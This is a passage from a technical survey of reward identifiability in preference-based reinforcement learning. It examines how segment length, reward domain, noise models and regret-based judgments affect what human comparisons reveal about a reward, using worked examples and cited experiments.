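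Knox and colleagues call padding an imperfect fix because it adds an assumption about the task that isn't in the preference data, namely that people regard the time after the end as worth nothing. If finishing frees a robot for other useful work, people may reasonably prefer the segment that ends early for that reason. The learner would then mistake the value of the robot's free time for a negative reward on each step.

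Other ways of choosing the constant also involve assumptions, stated or not. Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned rewards to an average of zero. In a grid world where every step, including the last, has a reward of −1, this would make every reward 0, and the agent would no longer have any reason to reach the goal. According to Knox and colleagues, others limited the range of the learned rewards or penalised large values, without discussing what this implies about the task. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead adds 50 pairs of segments with computer-generated answers to each data set, partly to counter the shift by a constant.

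Christiano and colleagues avoided the worst of the problem by removing runs of variable length. When a simulated robot fell over, the run continued, and the agent had to learn about a penalty for falling. In the Atari games, they hid the end of each game from the agent, so it experienced successive games as one continuous run. They explained that an early ending reveals information about the task (an agent might learn that falling is bad from the fact that it ends the run). The change also makes a constant shift in reward harmless. Knox and colleagues note that many researchers force runs to a fixed length, but that nobody, as far as they know, had justified the practice on these grounds.

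The people who judged the Atari clips had to treat any clip that began after the agent had died as average play. This resembles padding, except that it assigns the average reward to the time after death instead of zero. Since the learner shifted its rewards to an average of zero, the two conventions probably had nearly the same effect.

### One-step segments and the discount

When segments are one step long, the partial return is just the reward, so people's answers determine all rewards up to a constant. This holds whether or not the task has terminal states. It also holds for any discount γ, because a one-step segment has no second reward for γ to shrink. This is a drawback when γ is unknown, since the answers give no information about it.

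If the rewards in the fork are changed so that turning right gives 1, leaving u gives 2, and the other two steps give 0, then going right returns 1 and going left returns 2γ. The agent should therefore go left if γ is above 0.5 and right if it is below. One-step comparisons show that the reward for leaving u is one higher than for turning right and two higher than for the other steps, but the probabilities of their outcomes don't depend on γ. If people also compared the two whole runs, the log-odds of choosing left at β = 1 would be 2γ − 1, and the learner could solve for γ. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't change these log-odds, since both runs have two steps.

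Knox and colleagues count this as a separate way in which partial return fails to identify the optimal policies. The fix is to treat the discount as known, as Skalse and colleagues do, so whoever collects the data has to supply a discount with it. Knox and colleagues point out that one-step segments are common in training language models, so the issue matters in practice.

In practice, longer segments still seem more useful. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short segments nearly as fast as single states, and that comparing segments helps the learner significantly more. Knox and colleagues tested lengths from 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated tasks, with a computer answering according to partial return. The learner found near-optimal behaviour more often with longer segments. The rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80 for noiseless answers and 0.51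 for noisy ones.

They attribute this to longer segments covering more combinations of events, even though longer segments make it harder to tell which step led to the preference. The way they generated the segments may also have contributed. Each segment started before the end of the task and continued with random actions, so a longer one was more likely to run past the end and help determine the constant. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

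### Restricted lengths in later work

No published work since 2023 appears to have answered the question that Skalse and colleagues left open, though several papers come close. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proves that choices between segments determine the reward up to a positive rescaling and a constant shift, but it assumes that people judge by bootstrapped return rather than partial return. *SP3O* examines which segment length is best when people can view only a limited number of time steps. If they can view N steps, they can compare N/(2L) pairs of segments of length L, so longer segments mean fewer pairs and noisier estimates. Very short segments have a different drawback in that paper's model, because an error in how people value the final state then counts almost in full. This trade-off concerns estimation error, whereas the constant shift remains undetermined however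 many pairs people compare.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) examines segments of unequal length. Its upper bound on the loss during learning is smallest when all segments are equally long, though the paper leaves open whether this is a fact about the problem or a weakness of the analysis. The result is not an argument against mixing lengths in comparisons, because the paper's feedback is a verdict or a total reward for each segment by itself. A constant shift in the reward doesn't cancel there as it does in a comparison of equally long segments, so equal lengths don't have the same drawback.

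*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* gives the closest published condition, for runs of a fixed number of steps. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle, and the learner has to find the weights. With a single objective, comparisons determine the weights if the differences between the compared runs' feature totals span the feature space.

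This condition implicitly rules out the constant shift. A shift requires a feature, or a combination of features, that equals 1 on every step. The total of that feature or combination is the same for all runs of equal length, so the differences have no component in that direction and the condition fails. This happens, for example, when the learner has a separate feature for every state-action pair, as it must if nothing is known about the reward in advance. A learner with only a few features can avoid this, but only because its designer has already excluded reward functions that differ by a constant.

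## How does the answer change if reward depends only on states, or on states and actions?

Limiting what the reward may depend on also excludes some reward functions before anyone makes a comparison. Most reward learners do this by looking for a reward over states or state-action pairs instead of transitions. As Skalse and colleagues point out, this restriction can only reduce the ambiguity, since it leaves fewer candidates. The size of the reduction depends on which states can follow which. But if people's preferences depend on something the restricted reward leaves out, a learner can fit its data as well as its model allows and still recommend the wrong action.

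### Which potentials survive

Comparisons of whole trajectories cannot distinguish R(s,a,s′) from R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If the learner considers only state-action rewards, the added term must not vary with the next state, so for each state and action, Φ must have the same value at all possible next states.

If every action has just one possible outcome, this condition holds automatically and every potential is still allowed. This is true of the fork, where both r and r′ are state-action rewards. If any state can follow any action, Φ must have the same value everywhere, so the only remaining ambiguity is a constant shift in the reward. If the task can also end after any action, Φ must be zero everywhere because it is zero at the end, so the comparisons determine the reward completely.

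Most tasks lie in between. In the endless task on a grid of 100 squares, with 400 state-action rewards and one start square, 100 numbers stay free if the grid wraps around at the edges and moves have fixed outcomes. If a move up may also take the agent left or right, and likewise for the other moves, the four neighbours of any square must share one value of Φ. With the grid coloured like a chessboard, all black squares must then have one value and all white squares another, which leaves two free numbers. If a move can also fail and leave the agent where it is, the two colours must share a value too, and only a constant shift remains free.

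Random transitions help because they produce runs that begin with the same state and action and then diverge. If reward depends only on states and actions, the first step earns the same reward in both runs, so any difference in return must come from later steps.

For example, suppose the fork is slippery, so that L leads to u with probability 0.8 and to v with probability 0.2, while R does the reverse. The reward r still gives 2 for leaving u. A second reward gives 0.8 for choosing L, 0.2 for choosing R, and nothing afterwards. Both rewards give an expected return of 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R, so an agent has the same reason to choose L under either. But suppose people compare a run in which L led to u with one in which L led to v. Under r, the returns are 1 and 0, so at β = 1 people prefer the first run 73 percent of the time. Under the second reward, both runs return 0.8, so people are evenly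 split.

Comparisons can therefore reveal more than demonstrations, in which the learner watches an agent act. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied agents that value varying their actions as well as reward, and so choose every action with some probability. They proved that watching such an agent leaves one number per state undetermined in a state-action reward, whether or not transitions are random. Skalse and colleagues remark that in the narrower domains, demonstrations by such agents leave the same ambiguity as comparisons of trajectories. This is true for deterministic tasks, but the slippery fork is a counterexample when outcomes are random.

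When segments have equal length, it makes little difference whether reward depends on states, on states and actions, or on transitions. Adding a constant to every reward is possible in all three cases, and the comparisons cannot detect it. The change to the chessboard rewards that undiscounted segments of even length could not detect is also possible in all three, because it depends only on the colour of the square the agent leaves.

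### State rewards in the fork

For a state reward, the added term must not vary with the action either. Φ must therefore have the same value at all states that can follow s, whichever action the agent takes in s. In the fork, this means Φ(u) = Φ(v).

There are now three unknown rewards, R(s), R(u) and R(v). Both runs include R(s), so it cancels, and comparing them gives

0.5R(u) − 0.5R(v) = 1, or R(u) − R(v) = 2.

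The two numbers that remain free are Φ(s) and the common value of Φ(u) and Φ(v). The reward r is still allowed, but r′ and r″ are ruled out because the reward they give for leaving s depends on the action.

The apparent conclusion that the person cares about the step out of u and not about reaching u depends on the convention that the agent collects a state's reward on leaving it. If the agent collected it on entry, the unknowns would be the rewards for entering u, v and the end, and the learner would keep r′ and exclude r.

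| Domain of the reward in the fork | Unknown rewards | Free numbers after comparing the two runs | Is r a candidate? | Is r′ a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 4 | 3 | yes | yes |
| States and actions | 4 | 3 | yes | yes |
| States, reward on leaving | 3 | 2 | yes | no |
| States, reward on entry | 3 | 2 | no | yes |

### Linked states

In larger tasks, the count depends on a graph of the states. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both, possibly by different actions, or if a chain of such pairs connects them.

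No published theorem seems to apply this idea to comparisons, but the result follows quickly from the theorem on whole trajectories. If two state rewards R and R′ give the same comparisons, then on every reachable transition

R′(s) − R(s) + Φ(s) = γΦ(s′).

The left side does not contain s′, so Φ has the same value at every state that can follow s, and therefore at all linked states. Kang (2026) proves the same step as a lemma about demonstrations in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Each group of linked states contributes one free number, except that a group containing a terminal state contributes none, and groups containing start states share one value because Φ must be equal at all start states. A start state to which the agent can never return forms a group by itself, as s does in the fork.

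On the deterministic grid, the four neighbours of each square are linked, so the squares again form two groups, one black and one white. With a state reward, comparisons of runs from a single square therefore determine 98 of the 100 degrees of freedom. With a state-action reward, they determined 300 of 400.

Cao and colleagues describe the kind of change that is still possible. On this grid, it adds c to the reward for leaving any black square and subtracts c/γ for leaving any white one. With γ = 0.5 and c = 1, a run that starts on black gains 1 on the first step and loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 on the second, and each later pair of steps cancels in the same way. If the agent could also stay where it is, it could reach either color from the same square, and the only possible change would be to add the same constant to every reward.

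Cao and colleagues proved that, if transitions are deterministic or each state has enough different actions, demonstrations determine a state reward up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. Comparisons don't need the condition on transitions or actions. If an agent has only one action, taking it reveals nothing, but people can still say which of its possible outcomes they prefer. Kang explains that random transitions can make demonstrations less informative because demonstrations depend only on the expected value of the next state, and a potential can vary a great deal between states without changing the relevant expectations.

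Researchers assumed state rewards before Cao and colleagues published their theorem. In 2017, for example, Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which learns both a reward and a potential from demonstrations and tries to separate them. Kang shows that this works with a state reward under further conditions, including linked states and deterministic transitions, but that the ambiguity returns if the learned reward may depend on actions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that assuming a state reward identifies one expert's reward under the same condition as observing a second expert with a different discount.

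Econometricians more often keep the state-action reward and fix the reward of one action in each state in advance. In a classic model of bus maintenance, for example, that action is replacing the engine, whose cost is known. This also works for comparisons in deterministic tasks. If R and R′ assign the same reward to the fixed-reward action in every state, then Φ(s) = γΦ(s′) whenever that action leads from s to s′. Repeating this n times gives Φ(s) = γⁿΦ(sₙ), which goes to zero as n grows, so Φ is zero everywhere. This approach requires knowing one reward per state.

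### Runs that stop after a fixed number of steps

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) reached what looks like a much more favourable result for state-action rewards. They call two reward functions trajectory-equivalent if both give the same difference in return between any two runs from the same start state, which is the information that Boltzmann comparisons of those runs provide. They assume that the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other. Trajectory-equivalent rewards then differ only by a constant if the runs are long enough and the task is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. A single state in which the agent can stay put makes such a task aperiodic.

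On a deterministic grid where the agent can stay put, comparing endless runs from one corner leaves 100 free parameters in a state-action reward, while Kim and colleagues' theorem leaves only one. The results differ because Kim and colleagues' runs stop after a fixed number of steps, T, wherever the agent is. Shaping then changes the return by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term vanishes in endless runs, but here it varies with the final state, so comparisons can reveal it. These runs are in effect equal-length segments that all start in the same state.

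A three-state task from Cao and colleagues makes the difference concrete. From A the agent can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. If people compare undiscounted runs of seven steps from A under a state reward, only the number of times the agent leaves each state matters:

| Run, by the states the agent leaves | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A | 4 | 3 | 0 |
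| A, C, B, A, C, B, A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A, B, A, C, B, A, B | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The third run's return exceeds the second's by R(B) − R(C), and the first's exceeds the second's by R(A) + R(B) − 2R(C). These two differences determine all three rewards up to an additive constant. If the runs were endless and discounted, two numbers would remain undetermined, because B and C are linked but A is not linked to either.

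With a discount, the advantage of stopping early soon becomes too small to use as runs get longer. At γ = 0.9, a difference of 1 between the potentials of two final states changes the return of a 100-step run by less than 0.00003. Stopping early also doesn't help on a chessboard where the agent must move at every step, because all runs of a given length from the same square leave black squares the same number of times, and likewise for white squares. No choice of T therefore reveals how much reward belongs to each colour. Kim and colleagues give the example of a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values from its path through a maze, and advise designing the maze so that the mouse can also stay still.

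Kim and colleagues study demonstrations, but in a deterministic task with one start state, their agent produces each run with a probability proportional to the exponential of that run's return, so the ratio of two runs' frequencies equals the odds in a Boltzmann comparison with β = 1. This equality fails when outcomes are random. In their counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the agent does, and one state gives 10 more reward than the others. The agent's choices don't affect its reward, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which state is better. People comparing its runs, however, would prefer those that visited that state more often.

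### When the domain is too small

Restricting the reward to states, or to states and actions, reduces ambiguity by assuming that people don't care about what is left out. If they do care, the learned reward can be wrong in a way that more data will not correct.

Take a version of the gamble in which risk wins 3 with probability 0.3 and loses 1 with probability 0.7. Its expected reward is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2, and safe gives 0, so risk is the better action. People see how each gamble turned out and compare it with a run in which the agent played safe. At β = 1, they prefer

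- a win to playing safe with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³) = 0.953;
- a loss to playing safe with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269.

A learner with a transition reward converts each probability separately, recovers 3 and −1, and arrives at the correct average of 0.2. A learner with a state-action reward has only one number, x, for the action risk, so it has to predict the same probability for wins and losses. The x that makes the answers most probable is the one that matches the average,

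0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.474,

which gives x = log(0.474/0.526) = −0.10. The learner concludes that risk is worse than playing safe, and further answers only bring its estimate closer to −0.10.

The error arises because a choice probability can't rise above 1. A win of 3 already beats playing safe 95 percent of the time, so the size of a big win hardly affects the average, which depends mostly on how often risk loses. At β = 0.1 the probabilities stay near one half, where the curve is almost straight, and the learned reward is 0.19, which is nearly right. The same effect can hide rare, large losses. If risk wins 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 with probability 0.1, its expected reward is −1.1, but the average choice probability is 0.658, so the learned reward is +0.65.

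*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces a transition reward with its average over next states. In this gamble, that would be harmless if the learner first recovered the rewards 3 and −1 and then averaged them. The learner goes wrong if it instead averages people's answers and converts that average into a reward.

*State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Ma and Yu, 2018) makes a similar point about planning. In its example, a shop with an empty warehouse orders two units for a total of 8 and can sell each for 8. Depending on demand, the reward is −8, 0 or 8, with a mean of 0. Replacing the reward with its mean gives wrong results for anything that depends on the rest of the distribution, such as the chance of a large loss. The average probability of a Boltzmann choice also depends on the whole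 distribution, so averaging the reward first changes it.

The learner can detect the problem if the data record the outcomes. The fitted model predicts that people prefer risk to safe 47 percent of the time, but they do so 95 percent of the time after a win and 27 percent after a loss. When people compare a win with a loss, the model predicts an even split, but they choose the win 98 percent of the time. The overall rate alone would not reveal the problem, because the model matches it exactly.

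Whether a domain that is too small does harm can also depend on what people compare. Suppose the true reward in the original fork is r′, which gives 1 for the step from s to u, and the learner uses a state reward. Comparisons of the two whole runs fit perfectly with R(u) − R(v) = 2, because the learner can move the reward to a later step, where a state reward can represent it. The agent then correctly goes left. Now suppose people compare one-step segments instead, with every pair of steps equally common in the data. They treat leaving u and leaving v alike, so the learner sets R(u) = R(v) and can't move the reward there. A state reward also gives both steps out of s the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer left to right.

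### Auxiliary states

Skalse and colleagues mention a standard remedy, which is to add states that record what the smaller domain leaves out. In the gamble, risk would lead to a new state, either "won" or "lost", and the agent would collect 3 on leaving "won" or −1 on leaving "lost". The reward would then depend only on the state.

*Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) does this systematically by turning every transition into a state, and Ma and Yu extend the construction to random rewards. When the agent goes from s to s′ by action a, the new process enters a state labelled (s,a,s′) and gives the reward for that transition one step later. Dividing the reward by γ makes up for the delay. Apart from this scaling and an initial zero, every run keeps its sequence of rewards, so its return stays the same. The drawback is a larger task. The slippery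 grid has 100 squares, four moves and three possible outcomes per move, so it would need 1,200 such states plus a starting state.

Adding enough states to represent any transition reward also brings back the ambiguity that the smaller domain had removed. The states that can follow (s,a,s′) are all the transitions that begin in s′. They are linked, so they must share one value of the potential, Ψ(s′). Likewise, (s,a,s′) itself begins in s, so its potential is Ψ(s). Shaping therefore adds γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) to the reward of each new state, which is ordinary potential shaping of a transition reward.

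Using auxiliary states also requires data about them, which Skalse and colleagues warn may not exist. Suppose people saw how each gamble turned out, but the data set records only that the agent chose risk and which run people preferred. The learner may know that "won" and "lost" exist, and even that their probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, but it observes only the average preference rate of 0.474. Rewards of 3 and −1 produce this average, as does a reward of −0.10 for both outcomes. Risk is the better action under the first pair of rewards and the worse one under the second, and more answers of this kind could not show which pair is right.

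## How much depends on the way people err?

As the fork showed, how often people make mistakes in a Boltzmann comparison reveals how much better one option is than the other (cardinal information). If they never made mistakes, their answers would reveal only which option is better (ordinal information).

A learner that knows the Boltzmann frequencies can work out what error-free people would answer, because the option people choose more than half the time has the higher return. Error-free answers, however, are not enough to work out the frequencies. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat noisy comparisons as more informative, but they stress that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

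### What the order alone determines

If people compare segments of every length and never err, the remaining ambiguity about the reward depends on the task. Skalse and colleagues proved a lower and an upper bound on it. At least the scale remains unknown, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes an answer. At most, the learner could confuse the true reward with one that ranks all possible transitions in the same order and gives 0 to the same transitions. The comparisons would reveal any other change, because comparing one-step segments with each other shows the order of the individual rewards, and comparing them with the empty segment shows their signs.

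Each bound is exact in some tasks. For example, only the scale of the reward remains undetermined if an agent can repeat two actions in a single state, with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once ties with taking the worse action twice, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards. In the gamble, the ambiguity reaches the upper bound. Each run has only one step with a reward, so people never compare one reward with a sum of several. Their answers are therefore consistent with any positive reward for a win and any negative reward for a loss.

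For error-free comparisons of whole trajectories, Skalse and colleagues proved only a lower bound on the ambiguity. These comparisons leave open at least the scale of the reward function and everything that Boltzmann comparisons leave open. The bound is exact in the fork, where the answers show that going left returns more than going right, and rescaling and shaping r can produce every reward function with that property. It isn't exact in the gamble, where lowering the reward for a win from 11 to 9 leaves the order of the three outcomes unchanged. No combination of rescaling and shaping can make that change to the reward, because shaping a one-step task only subtracts the same number from every reward.

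Skalse and colleagues also argue that the order of all segments determines the order of all whole runs, because a run's return is the limit of the returns of its opening segments. This is true except for some ties. With γ = 0.5, a run that earns 1 at once and nothing afterwards ties with an endless run that earns 0.5 on every step. Every finite segment of the endless run has a return below 1. That would also be true if each step earned 0.4, but the endless run's return would then be 0.8 and the two runs would no longer tie.

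### Two tasks in which the order is not enough

Knox and colleagues use the gamble to show that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best action. With even odds and a loss of −10, the expected reward of taking the risk is 0.5 if a win gives 11, so the agent should take it. If a win gives 9, the expected reward is −0.5, and the agent should play safe. In both cases, error-free people prefer a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss, so collecting more of their answers would not show which action is best.

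Showing people longer stretches of behaviour wouldn't help either, because these one-step segments are already whole runs. The difficulty is that people rank outcomes, while the agent has to choose between actions whose outcomes depend on chance. (If people judged by regret instead, Knox and colleagues prove, even error-free answers would identify the optimal policies.)

Knox and colleagues' other counterexample involves no chance. An agent at the start can take a shortcut that ends the task at once and gives −10, or move to a second state, where it can end the task or go back. Every step except the shortcut gives the same reward, x, and there is no discount. People compare one-step segments. The numbers here are one instance of their general recipe for such tasks.

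| | x = −4 | x = −6 |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | every other step beats the shortcut | every other step beats the shortcut |
| Return of the shortcut | −10 | −10 |
| Return of the detour through the second state | −8 | −12 |
| Best first move | detour | shortcut |

Longer segments don't solve the problem if the detour grows with them. With two-step segments and two states on the detour, the detour takes three steps. Its return is then −9 if the ordinary reward is −3 per step and −12 if it is −4, again on either side of −10. The possible partial returns, including those of segments that run past the end, are 0, −3, −6, −10 and −13 under the first reward function and 0, −4, −8, −10 and −14 under the second, and the order of the segments is the same under both.

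The detour is always one step longer than a segment, so people never see all of it next to the shortcut. If they compared whole runs, their answers would reveal which is better. In any deterministic task, error-free comparisons of whole runs determine the optimal actions in every state the agent can reach, so ordinal information can be enough. The learner only has to look at runs that share the same path to a state and differ afterwards.

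### Choosing between lotteries

People can give cardinal information without making any mistakes if they compare lotteries, meaning probability distributions over whole trajectories. Suppose someone always prefers the lottery with the higher expected return. Skalse and colleagues proved that these preferences leave exactly the same ambiguity as Boltzmann comparisons of whole trajectories with a known β, except that the scale is also undetermined. The result rests on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that preferences between lotteries determine a utility function up to a positive factor and an added constant.

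In the gamble, a learner could vary the chance q of winning until the person had no preference between gambling and playing safe. If a win gives w, this happens when qw = 10(1 − q), or q = 10/(w + 10). This value of q is 0.476 for a win of 11 and 0.526 for a win of 9, so at even odds the person would take the gamble if a win gives 11 but refuse it if a win gives 9.

Every policy produces a lottery over trajectories, so preferences between these lotteries rank all policies directly. But to compare lotteries, people have to understand the odds and weigh them correctly, which they don't have to do when comparing two finished runs.

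### How much noise is useful?

In principle, people's answers reveal whether a win in the gamble is worth 11 or 9 under any amount of Boltzmann noise. At β = 1, however, people would wrongly prefer playing safe to a win about once in 60,000 answers if a win is worth 11 and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9, so telling these rates apart takes tens of thousands of answers. At β = 0.1, people would choose the win 75 percent of the time if it is worth 11 and 71 percent if it is worth 9, and about 500 answers put the two rates two standard errors apart.

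Too much noise also hides the difference. For a known β, an answer is most informative about the size of a difference when β times that difference is about 2.4, which means people choose the better option 92 percent of the time. In the gamble, this corresponds to β ≈ 0.24, and about 230 answers are then enough. An experimenter who trains people to be more accurate may therefore learn less about how strong their preferences are.

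### When the temperature is unknown

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) breaks the Boltzmann formula into three assumptions: the difference in score follows a logistic distribution, its mean is the true difference in reward, and its scale is fixed at one.

If the scale β is unknown but the same in every comparison, the learner loses only the scale of the reward, because choices depend only on the product of β and the score. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, doubling the temperature reduces how often people judge a pair correctly from 90 percent to 75 percent.

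The scale of the reward doesn't affect which policies are optimal, but it matters when the agent weighs reward against something else. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) considers agents that should stay close to a reference policy. If a fixed penalty applies to departures from that policy, doubling all rewards makes the agent depart further. The paper instead limits the average departure, so the scale has no effect.

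It is worse if the temperature varies and the learner ignores this. Take the version of the gamble in which a win gives 3 with probability 0.3 and a loss gives −1 with probability 0.7, so that risk is worth 0.2 on average. Suppose everyone has this reward function, but half of the people answer with β = 1 and half with β = 0.1. If the learner pools their answers, it sees these rates:

- 76.4 percent prefer a win to playing safe;
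- 62.8 percent prefer playing safe to a loss;
- 79.0 percent prefer a win to a loss.

If people compare each outcome only with playing safe, a learner that assumes β = 1 converts the first two rates into rewards of 1.17 for a win and −0.52 for a loss. The average reward for taking the risk is then −0.015, so the agent plays safe. The learner gets the ratio of win to loss wrong as well as the scale, since it finds 2.2 to 1 and the true ratio is 3 to 1. If it fitted each group separately, it would find rewards of 3 and −1 for one group and 0.3 and −0.1 for the other, and both pairs favour risk.

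### When no Boltzmann model fits

The pooled answers also show how a learner could notice the problem. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that a Boltzmann model fits comparison data exactly when each option can be given a positive number so that the odds of choosing one option over another equal the ratio of their numbers. The odds of A over C must then equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Here the odds are 3.23 for a win over safe and 1.69 for safe over a loss, so if a Boltzmann model fit, the odds for a win over a loss would be 5.45, but they are 3.77.

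Pukdee and colleagues proved that when no Boltzmann model fits, standard training with unlimited data finds the model whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ), averaged over pairs and weighted by how often people compared each one. The learned reward therefore depends on how often each pair is compared. If all three pairs in the pooled gamble are equally common, the best fit is 1.05 for a win and −0.43 for a loss. Risk then averages +0.016 instead of −0.015, so the agent takes it, even though people's rewards and errors haven't changed.

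A good fit doesn't prove that the learned scores measure what people value. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Boltzmann model fits perfectly whenever the winning and losing options come from two independent sources. This happens when an experimenter pairs outputs from a "good" generator with outputs from a "bad" one and labels the good generator's outputs as the winners. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of the good generator's probability of producing it to the bad generator's.

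### When the law of errors is unknown

A learner may not need to know exactly how the choice probability depends on the difference in reward, as long as the probability rises with the difference and the same law applies to every pair. If people prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C, the two differences in reward must be equal, so the difference between A and C is twice as large.

This is enough to solve the gamble with even odds. If people prefer a win to playing safe more often than they prefer playing safe to a loss, a win must be worth more than 10, and the agent should take the risk. The learner can work this out from the two frequencies without knowing the formula that produced them.

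Kallus generalizes the argument. Suppose two reward functions fit the same data, each with its own law of errors. Then some increasing function m turns the reward differences under one into those under the other. Differences add up along a chain from A to B to C, so m(x + y) = m(x) + m(y), and an increasing function with this property can only multiply by a constant. With three or more options, and comparisons that cover differences of nearly every size, the rewards are therefore determined up to a positive factor and a constant, which may vary with the context in which people choose. In a task with only a few outcomes, the comparisons cover few differences, and the learner gets only a range for each reward.

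Error rates don't reveal the size of reward differences if the law linking the two varies from pair to pair. Suppose the better option still wins more than half the time, but by a margin that depends on the pair. Kallus points out that any reward function that gives the differences the same signs then fits the answers equally well. The learner has only ordinal information and can't solve the gamble, however noisy the answers are. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, though, the learner can still recover the weights up to scale under suitable conditions.

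Such variation is likely. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) compares correcting an obvious spelling mistake in a written answer with removing dangerous medical advice from it. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected version in both cases, so a Boltzmann model assigns the two improvements about the same value. How often people choose an option reflects how easily they can see that it is better, which may not match how much the difference matters to them.

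### Tests with the wrong law

Kallus used simulated choices among ten actions to measure how much assuming the wrong law harms learning. The simulated people chose according to the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions, and a larger shift made their answers nearly random over a wider range of small differences. With 1,000 comparisons per run and 1,000 runs, all methods did well when the shift was zero. As the shift grew, direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy on the assumption of Boltzmann choices, got steadily worse. A method that estimated the law along with the policy did best throughout. A small experiment with a language model gave similar results, but it had only four repetitions.

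Another approach skips estimating the reward and uses comparisons only to decide which of two policies is better. In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) change a policy slightly at random, have people compare runs of the old and new versions, and move towards the new one if it wins most of the votes. They proved that this method approaches a policy that no small change improves, apart from an error that shrinks with more votes and larger batches of runs.

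The batches matter because a majority vote on single runs can pick the wrong policy. Suppose a risky policy wins 1 with probability 0.6 and loses 10 with probability 0.4. It loses 3.4 on average, but people who make no errors prefer its run to playing safe 60 percent of the time. If they compared batches of ten runs by average return, they would prefer the risky policy only when all ten of its runs won, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. A large batch is close to a lottery, so comparing large batches gives similar information to comparing lotteries. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be able to average many runs accurately.

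They tested the method on two simulated robots with one pair of runs per update. Simulated people followed either the Boltzmann model or a linear law, in which the choice probability rises in proportion to the difference until it reaches 1. The table gives the average return of the final policies.

| Method | Assumes Boltzmann choices? | HalfCheetah: Boltzmann / linear | Hopper: Boltzmann / linear |
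|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | no | 1,589 / 1,542 | 3,055 / 3,006 |
| ZPG, which also estimates the size of the difference | yes | 1,734 / 1,346 | 3,079 / 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy, which keeps the preferred policy | no | 169 / 224 | 1,858 / 1,443 |
| Learned reward followed by reinforcement learning | yes | 9 / −37 | 195 / 195 |

ZPG lost far more than Sign-SZPO when its assumption was wrong. But the evolution strategy, which assumes no law, lost even more on Hopper, so the linear answers may have been harder to learn from there. The learned reward did so badly under both laws that we can learn little from the test about how a wrong law affects reward learning.

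*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) goes further and argues that a learned reward only has to rank options as the true reward does, and that an ordinary classifier can learn this ranking. The ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished answers, but not to choose between actions with uncertain outcomes, as the gamble shows.

Whitfill and Slocum prove a similar limit for language models. No method that receives only error-free choices between answers to individual prompts can always select the model a developer would prefer, because one model may do better on most prompts while another does better on the few that matter most. They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgments, and by their own account each took only 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain choice.

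The amounts people named clustered more closely around the middle than they would under a logistic distribution, which Whitfill and Slocum count as evidence against the Boltzmann model. This is weak evidence, because the model's assumption concerns the errors people make on a given pair, not how differences in quality vary across pairs. They also found that a model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a 56 percent smaller squared error than one trained on choices. The amounts therefore contain information that the choices did not, though the comparison favours a model trained on the same kind of answer it has to predict, and nobody had to pay what they named.

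## What do comparisons identify if people judge by regret?

Error-free comparisons by partial return can't show whether to take the gamble, because people rank outcomes rather than actions. If people instead judged each action by its regret, meaning how much worse it is than the best available action, their answers would always reveal the optimal policies, with or without errors. But those answers would often reveal less about the reward function, because the same regrets fit many reward functions.

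### Judging decisions

For a segment σ of n steps, Knox and colleagues define regret as

regret(σ) = −[A\*(s₀,a₀) + γA\*(s₁,a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹A\*(sₙ₋₁,aₙ₋₁)].

Optimal actions add nothing to this sum and all other actions add a positive amount, so regret is never negative. The regret model is a Boltzmann comparison in which a segment's score is its negated regret.

In an undiscounted grid world, every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment moves two steps toward the goal and another moves two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so people who judge by partial return are evenly split. But each step away wastes one unit of reward and puts the agent one step further from the goal, so the second segment has a regret of 4 and the first a regret of 0. At β = 1, people who judge by regret prefer the first segment 98 percent of the time.

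If every action has only one possible outcome, the values of the intermediate states cancel, just as shaping terms do, and the formula becomes

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − [partial return + γⁿV\*(sₙ)].

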